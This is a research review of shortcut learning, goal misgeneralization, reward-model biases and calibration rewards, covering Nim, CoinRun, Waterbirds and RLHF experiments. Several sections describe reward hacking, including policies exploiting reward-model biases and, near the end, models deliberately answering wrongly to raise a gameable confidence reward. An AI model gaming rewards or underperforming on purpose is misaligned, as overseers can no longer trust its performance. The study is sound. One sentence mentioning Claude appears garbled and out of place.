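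*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* reports that, across several families of models, ordering deductive reasoning tasks by difficulty had no robust advantage over random sampling, either in supervised fine-tuning or in reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the proof, which compares a curriculum with training directly on the hardest problem. Random sampling still gives the model some easy tasks. Neither result concerns tasks chosen because a suspected heuristic would fail on them, which is the kind of curriculum needed in the Nim example.

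### Wrong labels and rules without a halfway point

Nim with several piles is harder to learn. To find the winning move, a player can write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. The player to move is in a losing position exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. With piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, written 001, 011, 101 and 111, the columns contain two, two and four ones, so the player to move should lose.

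The parity of a string of binary digits is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any one digit changes the parity, so in a random string of 100 digits, knowing 99 of them gives no clue to the answer. A network therefore cannot do better than chance by relying on only some of the digits.

Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested how wrong labels affect this kind of learning. They trained a small recurrent network on strings of 20 to 100 digits, mixing easy strings that were mostly zeros with harder ones. They allowed up to 7.5 million training steps and counted a run as successful if accuracy exceeded 95%. Even with correct labels, fewer of their ten runs succeeded as the strings got longer.

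Zhou and Riis then mislabelled some of the examples, to imitate a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Such a program may label all of the winner's positions as winning, including those that a better opponent would have won. Since these errors should become rarer as the program improves, they reduced the share of wrong labels once the network's accuracy passed 50%. At 75% accuracy, the share was half its starting value. The network could still learn the rule for strings of 20 digits when 45% of labels were wrong at the start, but with 100 digits, a starting share above 5% could prevent it from learning.

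About 95% of the labels in the longer task were right, so they still contained plenty of information. The rule was hard to find by gradual adjustment, and a few errors made this harder. These errors were random, so they did not favour any particular wrong rule. But if an annotator consistently preferred longer answers, the errors would all favour the same shortcut, and more data would strengthen it.

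Self-play programs have trouble with Nim, though the parity experiment does not show that wrong labels are the cause. In *Impartial Games* (2022), a trained program gave 97.9% probability to the winning move at the start of a five-pile game, but its search went wrong in a later position. Its good play from familiar positions was therefore not evidence that it had learned the general rule.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2026) improved learning by changing the input. The task was to restore a balanced position, one with an even number of ones in every column, after the opponent had disturbed it. With a million examples of 20-pile positions, a network that saw only the current board had low accuracy, but one that also saw the previous board learned the task. If the previous board was balanced, the player can work out what changed instead of computing parity across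 all 20 piles. Better feedback may therefore not be the best remedy when a learner keeps missing a rule.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement-learning agents can learn a shortcut in place of the intended goal. In the CoinRun experiments, the coin was normally at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

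Measuring that behaviour takes care because an agent may run into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent with the coin always at the end, then moved the coin. The agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference could reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

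The mistaken rule was harder to correct in other environments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a wider area around that corner. As the area grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

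A shortcut can also persist when it matches the true goal only imperfectly. In a game with keys and chests, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up one key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting keys was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless. One likely reason is that keys gave it more frequent signs of progress than chests did.

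### Choosing levels by regret

Placing the coin at random works if a designer already suspects that the agent is relying on position. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that does not depend on that suspicion. During training, a program called the adversary searches for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its reward is far below the best possible on that level.

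Suppose a mouse earns one point for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns an average of 0.99, so correcting it would barely raise its reward in ordinary training. But its regret can be as high as 1 on the other levels, so the adversary keeps choosing them until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. An adversary that looked only for low rewards might choose mazes in which the mouse cannot reach the cheese. Regret on those mazes is zero, because no agent could do better.

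Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about this difference, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1 in the first:

1. Suppose ordinary training finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If the share of levels that separate the true goal from the shortcut is no greater than ε, that policy may pursue the shortcut wherever the two conflict.
2. Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. On any mixture of the available levels, its average reward is then within ε of the best possible.

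The second result follows because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore zero, and the trained policy's regret is at most ε on each level. The first result shows only that training may find the shortcut, not how likely it is to do so.

The experiments used three simple maze games. The cheese was usually in the corner in one and on a dish in another, and the third used keys and chests. The researchers set the share of levels that separated the true goal from the shortcut to zero or to values from 0.001% to 10%. In the corner and key games, ordinary training produced agents that followed the wrong goal until this share reached about 10%, while in the dish game 1% was enough to prevent this.

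All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the corner game, and some worked at lower shares. The most successful version could edit levels as well as reuse them, and it used a separate algorithm to calculate the best achievable reward on each level. It worked at every nonzero share tested in all three games.

Without that algorithm, a method has to estimate the best achievable reward, for example from the highest reward the agent has earned on the level. In the key game, the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate could be too low and make the agent's regret look small. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training on random levels.

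The adversary also needs a way to reach informative levels. If the original training mix contained none, editing levels helped only when the edits could create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on these rare levels, though they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. The method can therefore correct an agent that learned a shortcut under a sound reward, but only if that reward is also reliable in unusual cases.

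### Many small rules in arithmetic

The Nim and maze experiments begin with a list of suspected shortcuts. For arithmetic in language models, researchers know the correct procedure but have to discover what the model does instead. Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics" by searching inside the model. They ran the model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed.

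The researchers identified a set of components that accounted for 96% of performance when they replaced the activity of everything else with its average. About 45% of the important nodes for each operation were unique to it, so practice that corrects subtraction might not correct addition.

The finding that 91% of the most important nodes followed recognisable rules depends partly on a cutoff the researchers chose. They counted a node as following a rule if the overlap between the sums that activated it and the sums covered by the rule exceeded 0.6. They also disabled the nodes for one rule at a time and compared the model's accuracy on sums the rule covered with its accuracy on other sums. This test provides stronger evidence because it checks whether the nodes contribute to the answer.

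Nikankin and colleagues also examined earlier stages of training. The heuristics developed gradually and did not replace an earlier mechanism. Their combination already explained most of the model's arithmetic accuracy early on. In Nim, a designer may be able to target one intermediate rule. A curriculum for arithmetic is harder to design because hundreds of rules each contribute a little to an answer, and there may be no single faulty rule to remove.

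These models, the newest from 2024, answered without writing out any steps, so the results do not show how a model calculates when it can write them out.

### When the right feature is already present

Researchers have also developed remedies for shortcuts in image classifiers. A standard test called Waterbirds uses pictures of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the water birds appear over water and 95% of the land birds over land, so a network can classify most of these images correctly by recognising the background.

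Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided such images into groups by bird and background, and trained the network to do well on whichever group it handled worst. Like the regret method, this gives rare but informative cases more influence. On its own, the training method helped little with large networks, because they could memorise the few unusual training images and still fail on new ones. It worked much better when the researchers added strong regularisation, which discourages memorising, or stopped training early.

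In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested a correction that needs less computation. They took a network trained on the biased images and retrained only its final layer, which combines the network's features into a decision, on a small set of images with balanced backgrounds. This matched or outperformed more elaborate methods on standard tests. Apparently, the network had already learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

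Suppose, as a simplification, that the final layer adds 1 point for the features of a water bird and 2 points for a water background, and subtracts the same amounts for a land bird and a land background. A water bird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a land bird. Reducing the weight on the background to 0.5 raises the score to 0.5, which corrects the answer without teaching the network anything new about birds. Reweighting would not help a Nim player that registers only whether a pile is odd or even, because that feature does not distinguish multiples of four from other even numbers.

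Both methods require knowing which images go against the usual pattern, or at least having a balanced set. This information is harder to get for text, and ordinary tests may not show that it is needed. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that detectors of fake news and sarcasm in three languages relied on the length of the text. Testing on a held-out 20% of a dataset could not expose this, because length predicted the answer there just as well as in the other 80%. The paper recommends also testing on a different dataset and checking accuracy with length controlled.

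*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) presents an automatic method for finding misleading training examples, based on how each example would change the model's weights. The method flags an example as likely to promote a shortcut if this change is poorly aligned with a reference change that represents genuine reasoning, and if it comes mainly from the final answer and not the steps before it. Such examples often have correct labels, so a search for labelling errors would miss them. The method needs no extra human annotation, but its results depend on how well the reference represents genuine reasoning.

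### What small tasks leave out

Even in a small game, researchers may not know every possible shortcut. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might have learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separated these explanations by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

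The critic, the part of the training system that predicts future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The agent and its critic had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same correct reward, which testing only one of them would not have revealed.

Sometimes the task does not determine the correct rule either. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. When the red line did not block its path, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow objects, but nothing in the training levels shows which the designer intended.

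Language models add a further difficulty because they may have read the solution. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) addresses this by disguising Nim. In one version, piles become light bulbs and players dim them instead of removing counters. In another, players add stones until they reach fixed targets. The possible moves and outcomes stay the same. A model that plays well only in the familiar version is probably relying on its wording. Success in every version is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the game and recalled the strategy. Every game also starts from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which allow at most 384 positions, few enough to memorise.

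For a chat assistant, no one can write down the equivalent of the multiple-of-four rule, and developers do not know all the cues the assistant may use. They can still test for a suspected shortcut by varying one cue at a time. But an assistant that passes may be relying on a cue nobody thought to vary, and developers do not have a known correct answer for every case.

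## Experiments on reward models learned from preferences

Developers of chat assistants use people's preferences in place of a known correct answer. A reward model trained on those preferences can learn to rely on a faulty cue in two ways. The comparisons may fit several rules equally well, as with the red and blue boxes, or the raters may give a cue too much weight. In the second case, even a reward model that predicts the raters' preferences perfectly is miscalibrated.

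### How raters' habits reach the reward model

Lamparth and colleagues gathered published evidence that raters tend to favour long answers, confident answers and answers that agree with them. On length, they cite Findeis and colleagues, who had a language model judge pairs of answers by a rule that prefers the longer one. The model's choices matched people's about 57% of the time in two large datasets. Some of the preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer often contains more information.

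A 57% preference for longer answers is slight, but training can magnify it. In the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^2.82, or about 17. If β is 0.02, the factor is more than a million. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the data.

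Hosking and colleagues found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, so their feedback was wrong about accuracy as well as style. Leng and colleagues found a similar bias in reward models, which gave identical answers higher scores when the stated confidence was higher. Sharma and colleagues found that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

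Replacing human raters with a language model changes the biases in the ratings but doesn't remove them. Language models are also biased towards long answers, though not in quite the same way as people.

### Finding the cues

The usual way to find a faulty cue is to change one feature of an answer without changing its meaning, then score it again. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It takes a pair of answers, leaves the rejected one unchanged, and uses simple rules to alter the surface of the preferred one, for example by removing formatting, padding or stock phrases. It discards any version that differs too much from the original, and in mathematics and code the numbers must stay the same.

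They then look at the margin, the number of points by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. If the margin changes a lot, or the rejected answer now scores higher, the reward model was relying on surface features. For an ordinary reward model, the margin changed a lot with several kinds of surface feature.

Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit in which Wang and colleagues searched for a wider range of cues. They rewrote answers to add various attributes without changing the length, then compared the reward model's scores with a separate language model's ratings. In a widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 10 of 17 candidate attributes raised the score even though the second model rated answers with them as worse. These attributes included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official, and triple spaces between words. A preference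 for triple spaces is hard to defend, but other disagreements may not be the reward model's errors, because the second model has biases of its own.

Researchers can also look for cues inside the reward model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, which can reveal a cue nobody had listed. A feature can be active without affecting the score, so they still have to suppress it and see whether the score changes.

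Internal measurements can also show that two cues are entangled. Beigi and colleagues found that answers exploiting a reward model's bias toward flattery occupied almost the same region of its internal space as answers exploiting its bias toward padding. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also worked on the other, and a policy trained to use only one also increased its use of the other. Cues that look separate to a person may therefore be hard to correct separately.

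### Subtracting the cue

The most direct repair is to estimate how much a cue adds to the score and subtract that amount. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published methods of doing this for length. Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve that predicts the score from the length, then subtract the curve's value from each answer's score. Fein and colleagues average the reward model's internal states for long answers and for short answers to the same prompts, take the difference between the two averages as the "length direction", and remove that direction before the model computes a score.

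For the re-test, a small language model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, before and after the repair. The prompts were 512 open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval test and 807 school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K.

Across all the AlpacaEval answers together, the fitted curve reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model chooses between, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On the mathematics problems it rose from 0.076 to 0.096. One reward model went from a mild preference for longer answers (+0.065) to a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.138).

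With the fitted curve, two of the five reward models chose better AlpacaEval answers, two chose worse ones, and the fifth showed no clear change. After an adjustment for length, the repaired models' choices had win rates between 48.2% and 51.2% against the original models' choices, where a rate above 50% favors the repaired model. On the mathematics problems, one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%.

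Removing the length direction worked better, bringing the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval. Four of them then chose better answers, with win rates from 51.5% to 54.4%. The fifth chose worse answers, with a win rate of 46.2%. Before the repair, that model slightly favoured shorter answers, so it did not have the preference for longer answers that the method is meant to correct.

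The fitted curve may still be useful despite these results. Lamparth and colleagues used the same untuned correction strength for every reward model, while Huang and colleagues leave the tuning to the user and report better results on one benchmark with a stronger correction. The adjusted win rate is also an imperfect measure. Yuan and colleagues moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for answers of different lengths, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence either way.

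Subtraction can also remove useful information. Bu and colleagues examined reward models that others had repaired by balancing the training data for length or by separating length from quality inside the model. Both repairs weakened the link between length and score but also made the reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer.

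### Reweighting the pairs or adding new ones

Liu and colleagues leave the score alone and change how much each comparison counts in training. They give less weight to a pair if the reward model's verdict on it depends heavily on surface features. The sensitivity of a pair is

s = (average change in margin) + μ × (share of altered versions that reverse the verdict),

where μ sets the penalty for reversals. The pair's weight is then 1 − s, but never less than 0.1.

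Suppose the preferred answer beats the other by a margin of 0.8 points, and two altered versions of it have margins of 0.5 and −0.1. The margin changes by 0.3 and 0.9, an average of 0.6, and the second version scores below the other answer. If μ is 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the pair gets 0.3 times the weight of a normal pair.

They trained reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and tested them on RM-Bench, which includes hard pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Reweighting raised accuracy on these pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. Guessing would score 50%, so after reweighting the models were no longer misled by style on balance, but they were still not good at judging quality when the worse answer had the more attractive style.

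The results depended heavily on when the researchers measured sensitivity. When they measured it only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with no reweighting. Measuring once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and updating the measurements throughout training gave the full gain. The pairs that encourage a reward model to rely on a cue can be identified only after the model has started relying on that cue.

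Reweighting cannot supply evidence that the data lack. In the box example, repainting the large box would change every margin in the same way. All the pairs would therefore lose the same weight, and colour would still explain the preferences as well as size does. The repainted pair would help only if the designer added it to the training data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this second approach with written answers. They trained on extra pairs that contrasted answers with and without an exaggerated feature, and the judging models' rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The extra pairs correct a bias only if they are labelled correctly. If the designer always marks the shorter version as better, the model will learn a bias towards short answers. Ye and colleagues trained the reward model to be less sensitive to several cues at once, and report that the resulting policies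 relied less on shortcuts.

### Asking raters for reasons

A rater who explains a choice can rule out a cue without seeing any new pairs. In the box example, "because the box is larger" is enough to settle the matter, provided the training procedure makes use of it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes such a procedure for simulated robots:

1. A language model that stays fixed turns the reason into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
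2. A second network turns the robot's attempt into a vector of the same length. The method splits this into a part that points along the reason and a remainder.
3. Each part contributes to the reward. Training requires the part along the reason to account for the rater's choice.
4. In the strict version, training also pushes the remainders of the two attempts to earn equal reward, so that colour, for instance, cannot explain the choice. A looser version only requires the reason to matter more than the remainder.

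An additional training term prevents the component along the reason from determining the entire reward, because the remaining component may still contain useful information about the task.

In the colour-swap test of the picking task, a reward model trained on preferences for that task alone ranked 54.0% of the new pairs correctly. Training on two tasks without reasons raised this to 60.0%, and the strict version, trained on two tasks with reasons, reached 82.0%, so most of the gain came from the reasons.

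How the procedure used the reasons was just as important. A simpler method that also had the reasons but did not restrict the remainder reached only 62.0%. When Hwang and colleagues removed the restriction from their own method, average accuracy after the swap fell from 87.2% to 72.6%. The unrestricted version reached just 63.3% in the picking task, but it did better than the restricted one in a different test with camera images, where raters had several possible reasons for each choice and a background colour was the misleading cue.

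Reasons take time to write, but accuracy in the picking task was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the pairs had them. Robots trained on the new rewards also succeeded more often after the colour swap.

However, no person wrote any of these reasons. In the cube experiments, a program generated the choices and attached the same true reason to every pair, that the cube was larger. People may not know what influenced their choices. Someone swayed by length may sincerely explain that the longer answer was more accurate. The method would then look for accuracy in the longer answers, and the reward model could end up rewarding length again as part of its measure of accuracy.

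### Checking the grader's rationale

Some reward models write out a rationale before they choose between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone whose presentation went badly. One is kind and happens to use a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. A reward model correctly picks the kind reply, but its rationale is that bullet points are easy to scan. Ordinary training still gives this verdict full reward.

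To measure how often a reward model reaches the right verdict with a faulty rationale, Lai and colleagues had a strong language model, Gemini-3-Pro, write a reference rationale for each pair. The same model then extracted the deciding factors from the reference and checked whether the reward model's rationale mentioned them. The researchers call a right verdict "spuriously correct" if its rationale fails this check.

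The distinction could matter when a reward model is used to train a policy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose correctly in 74.7% and 74.1% of pairs. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices were spuriously correct, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. When the researchers trained the same policy with each model, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose.

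Their fix gives the reward model a point only if its verdict is right and its rationale passes the check. They compared this with training on verdicts alone, then used each reward model to train a policy. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks.

| Reward model (14 billion parameters) | Right verdicts on HelpSteer3 | Share of these that were spuriously correct | Average score of the trained policy |
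|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and rationales | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone improved the verdicts but made the rationales worse. Checking the rationales as well improved both and produced the best policy. Results were similar with smaller reward models, where the average was 59.7 with the rationale check and 57.6 without it.

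With the best reward model, the policy gained between 13 and 34 points on each of the three general conversation benchmarks, but lost up to 1.4 points on each of the other five, which cover mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions. The conversation benchmarks are graded by language models, which may share some preferences with the language models that wrote and checked the rationales.

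Lai and colleagues also report that the share of pairs with both a right verdict and a sound rationale predicted the trained policy's average score far better than the share with a right verdict alone. On HelpSteer3 the correlations were 0.95 and 0.37, calculated from only a handful of reward models. The first two rows of the table don't fit the pattern, since the second reward model had worse rationales but produced a slightly better policy.

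A reward model could also learn to write acceptable rationales while still choosing by format, just as Claude described carrying the one when it had added another way. The better policies suggest that more than the wording changed, but a more direct test would be to alter the format of the answers and check whether the reward model's choice stays the same. The reference rationales also have a weakness, because for most of the data Gemini-3-Pro wrote them after seeing which answer was supposed to win. If a rater had chosen an answer for its length, the rationale would still contain a respectable reason for that choice.

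### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

All four repairs act on the reward model or its scores, but the developer wants a better policy. Lamparth and colleagues tested how penalising one cue during training affects the policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, using the Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues had audited. At each step the policy wrote four answers to a prompt, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four.

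The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They ran each setting four times with different random seeds, for 600 steps per run. They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. For TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely it was to be right.

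The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% intervals in brackets for the settings with no penalty and with the largest penalty. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 | 170 (161–179) |
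| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |

The penalty shortened the answers and did no apparent harm on MMLU. On TriviaQA, however, the model was right much less often and stated slightly more confidence. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.72 without a penalty to 0.65 with the largest penalty. Training without a penalty changed none of these TriviaQA results, so the penalty caused the harm.

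Lamparth and colleagues class the result as harmful bias substitution, since a confidence bias replaces a length bias. They argue that a model often writes more when it is unsure because it adds qualifications. A length penalty discourages those qualifications, and the reward model already favours confident answers, so both push the policy towards sounding sure.

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the change happened because the reward model gives confident answers higher scores. They suggest testing this by comparing its scores for answers of equal length. They also did not count refusals, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. They think an increase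 in refusals is unlikely, but Miao and colleagues saw excessively cautious refusals after a similar penalty.

The penalty did not make the model noticeably more sycophantic. When a user objected to a correct answer, the model abandoned it 58% of the time without a penalty and 60% with the largest one. It had done so 65% of the time before training, which left little room for an increase. There was some reason to expect an increase. In a separate analysis of 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

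The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the wide interval for TriviaQA accuracy suggests that the four runs differed considerably. There was also little verbosity to correct, since training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. The smaller penalty more than reversed that increase, and the accompanying loss of accuracy could be due to chance. Four runs are too few to show that the smaller penalty was harmless, but much of the damage may come from penalising length too heavily.

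### Whether better scores are enough

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test of the length repairs. Twelve others measured the policy's own answers and found an improvement, but did not report changes across a stated list of other cues. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers, so none reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

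A developer could reply that twelve of these repairs improved measured quality and that the improvement is worth a small shift in some other cue, which is often a sensible position. A missing measurement does not show that a repair failed, and the review's standard is strict, because any shift in another faulty cue rules out a clean success. The robot experiments also include a case where the correct rule is known and the trained policies did better.

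But the reply depends on how well the test measures quality. In the length-penalty runs, a developer who looked only at MMLU would have approved a model that had lost 15 percentage points of accuracy on open questions. Tests of the reward model alone are an even weaker guide, though they have some value. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' ranking on a standard benchmark correlated at 0.75 with the quality of the answers they picked from a set, and at 0.61 with the quality of the policies trained with them.

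Lamparth and colleagues tracked only three cues (length, confidence and sycophancy) and left out refusals and formatting. But once a developer has trained a policy and collected its answers, measuring a few more features of them takes little effort compared with the training.

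## Experiments on rewarding honest confidence

The corrections in Lamparth and colleagues' review did not measure confidence, but other researchers want to remove the habit of guessing confidently, which right-or-wrong grading encourages.

### Adding a confidence score to the reward

Damani and colleagues call their combined reward RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, using 20,000 questions adapted from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to guess. A program accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

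The researchers compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with three ways of getting better confidence estimates from the RLVR model after training. The first used a second language model of the same size, trained to predict whether each answer was right. The second used a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The third averaged the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer.

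The table shows accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last three columns give averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
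|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR with answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

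The RLVR figures are what one would expect from a model that states 100% confidence in every answer. If such a model were right 63% of the time, it would have a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The same calculation fits the other datasets, where RLVR worsened the model's calibration.

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The correction carried over only partly to the other datasets, where the error was about half that of the untrained model but still large, with an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy.

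Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. They also tried fine-tuning the model before RLCR on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This version had the best calibration, with an error of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on the other datasets. But it had the lowest accuracy on the other datasets, at 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone and 47.8% for the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned.

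### The stated number and the judgement behind it

A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% has a calibration error of zero, although its AUROC is 0.5. Its average Brier penalty is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. On HotpotQA the RLVR model's penalty was 0.37 and the RLCR model's was 0.21, so stating 62% every time would have achieved most of the improvement. The rest requires confidence that varies with the question. The RLCR model's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence did so, though far from perfectly.

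The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

They also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, though still lower than the RLVR model's. The RLCR model could therefore be very confident in one answer on one attempt and in a contradictory answer on the next.

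Some tasks may offer little for the model to base its confidence on. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) used RLCR with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Its calibration error was much lower with RLCR than with RLVR on medical diagnosis (0.02 versus 0.34) and on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs (0.13 versus 0.48). On short programming tasks the error was nearly the same (0.53 versus 0.56), although only about 28% of the programs were right. The difference may be because the medical and HotpotQA questions lacked information, which the model could learn to notice. The programming tasks were fully specified, so a hard one may have looked much like an easy one to the model.

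### When models gave up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues tested whether models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, would learn to answer wrongly on purpose when that increased their reward. When the reward depended only on accurate confidence, not on correct answers, answer accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

Some rewards gave credit for right answers but still let a model get a higher reward by failing on purpose. The outcome with these rewards depended on the dataset. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA questions from which the researchers had removed two paragraphs at random.

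| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With full log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, the model's correct answers fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is expected if the model was giving up selectively, because under that reward, answering with honest confidence earns more on average than giving up only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%.

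The incentive did not always have this effect. On DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, both gameable rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, another set, the doubled Brier penalty changed almost nothing, even on problems the model got right less than a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when a model will learn the trick.

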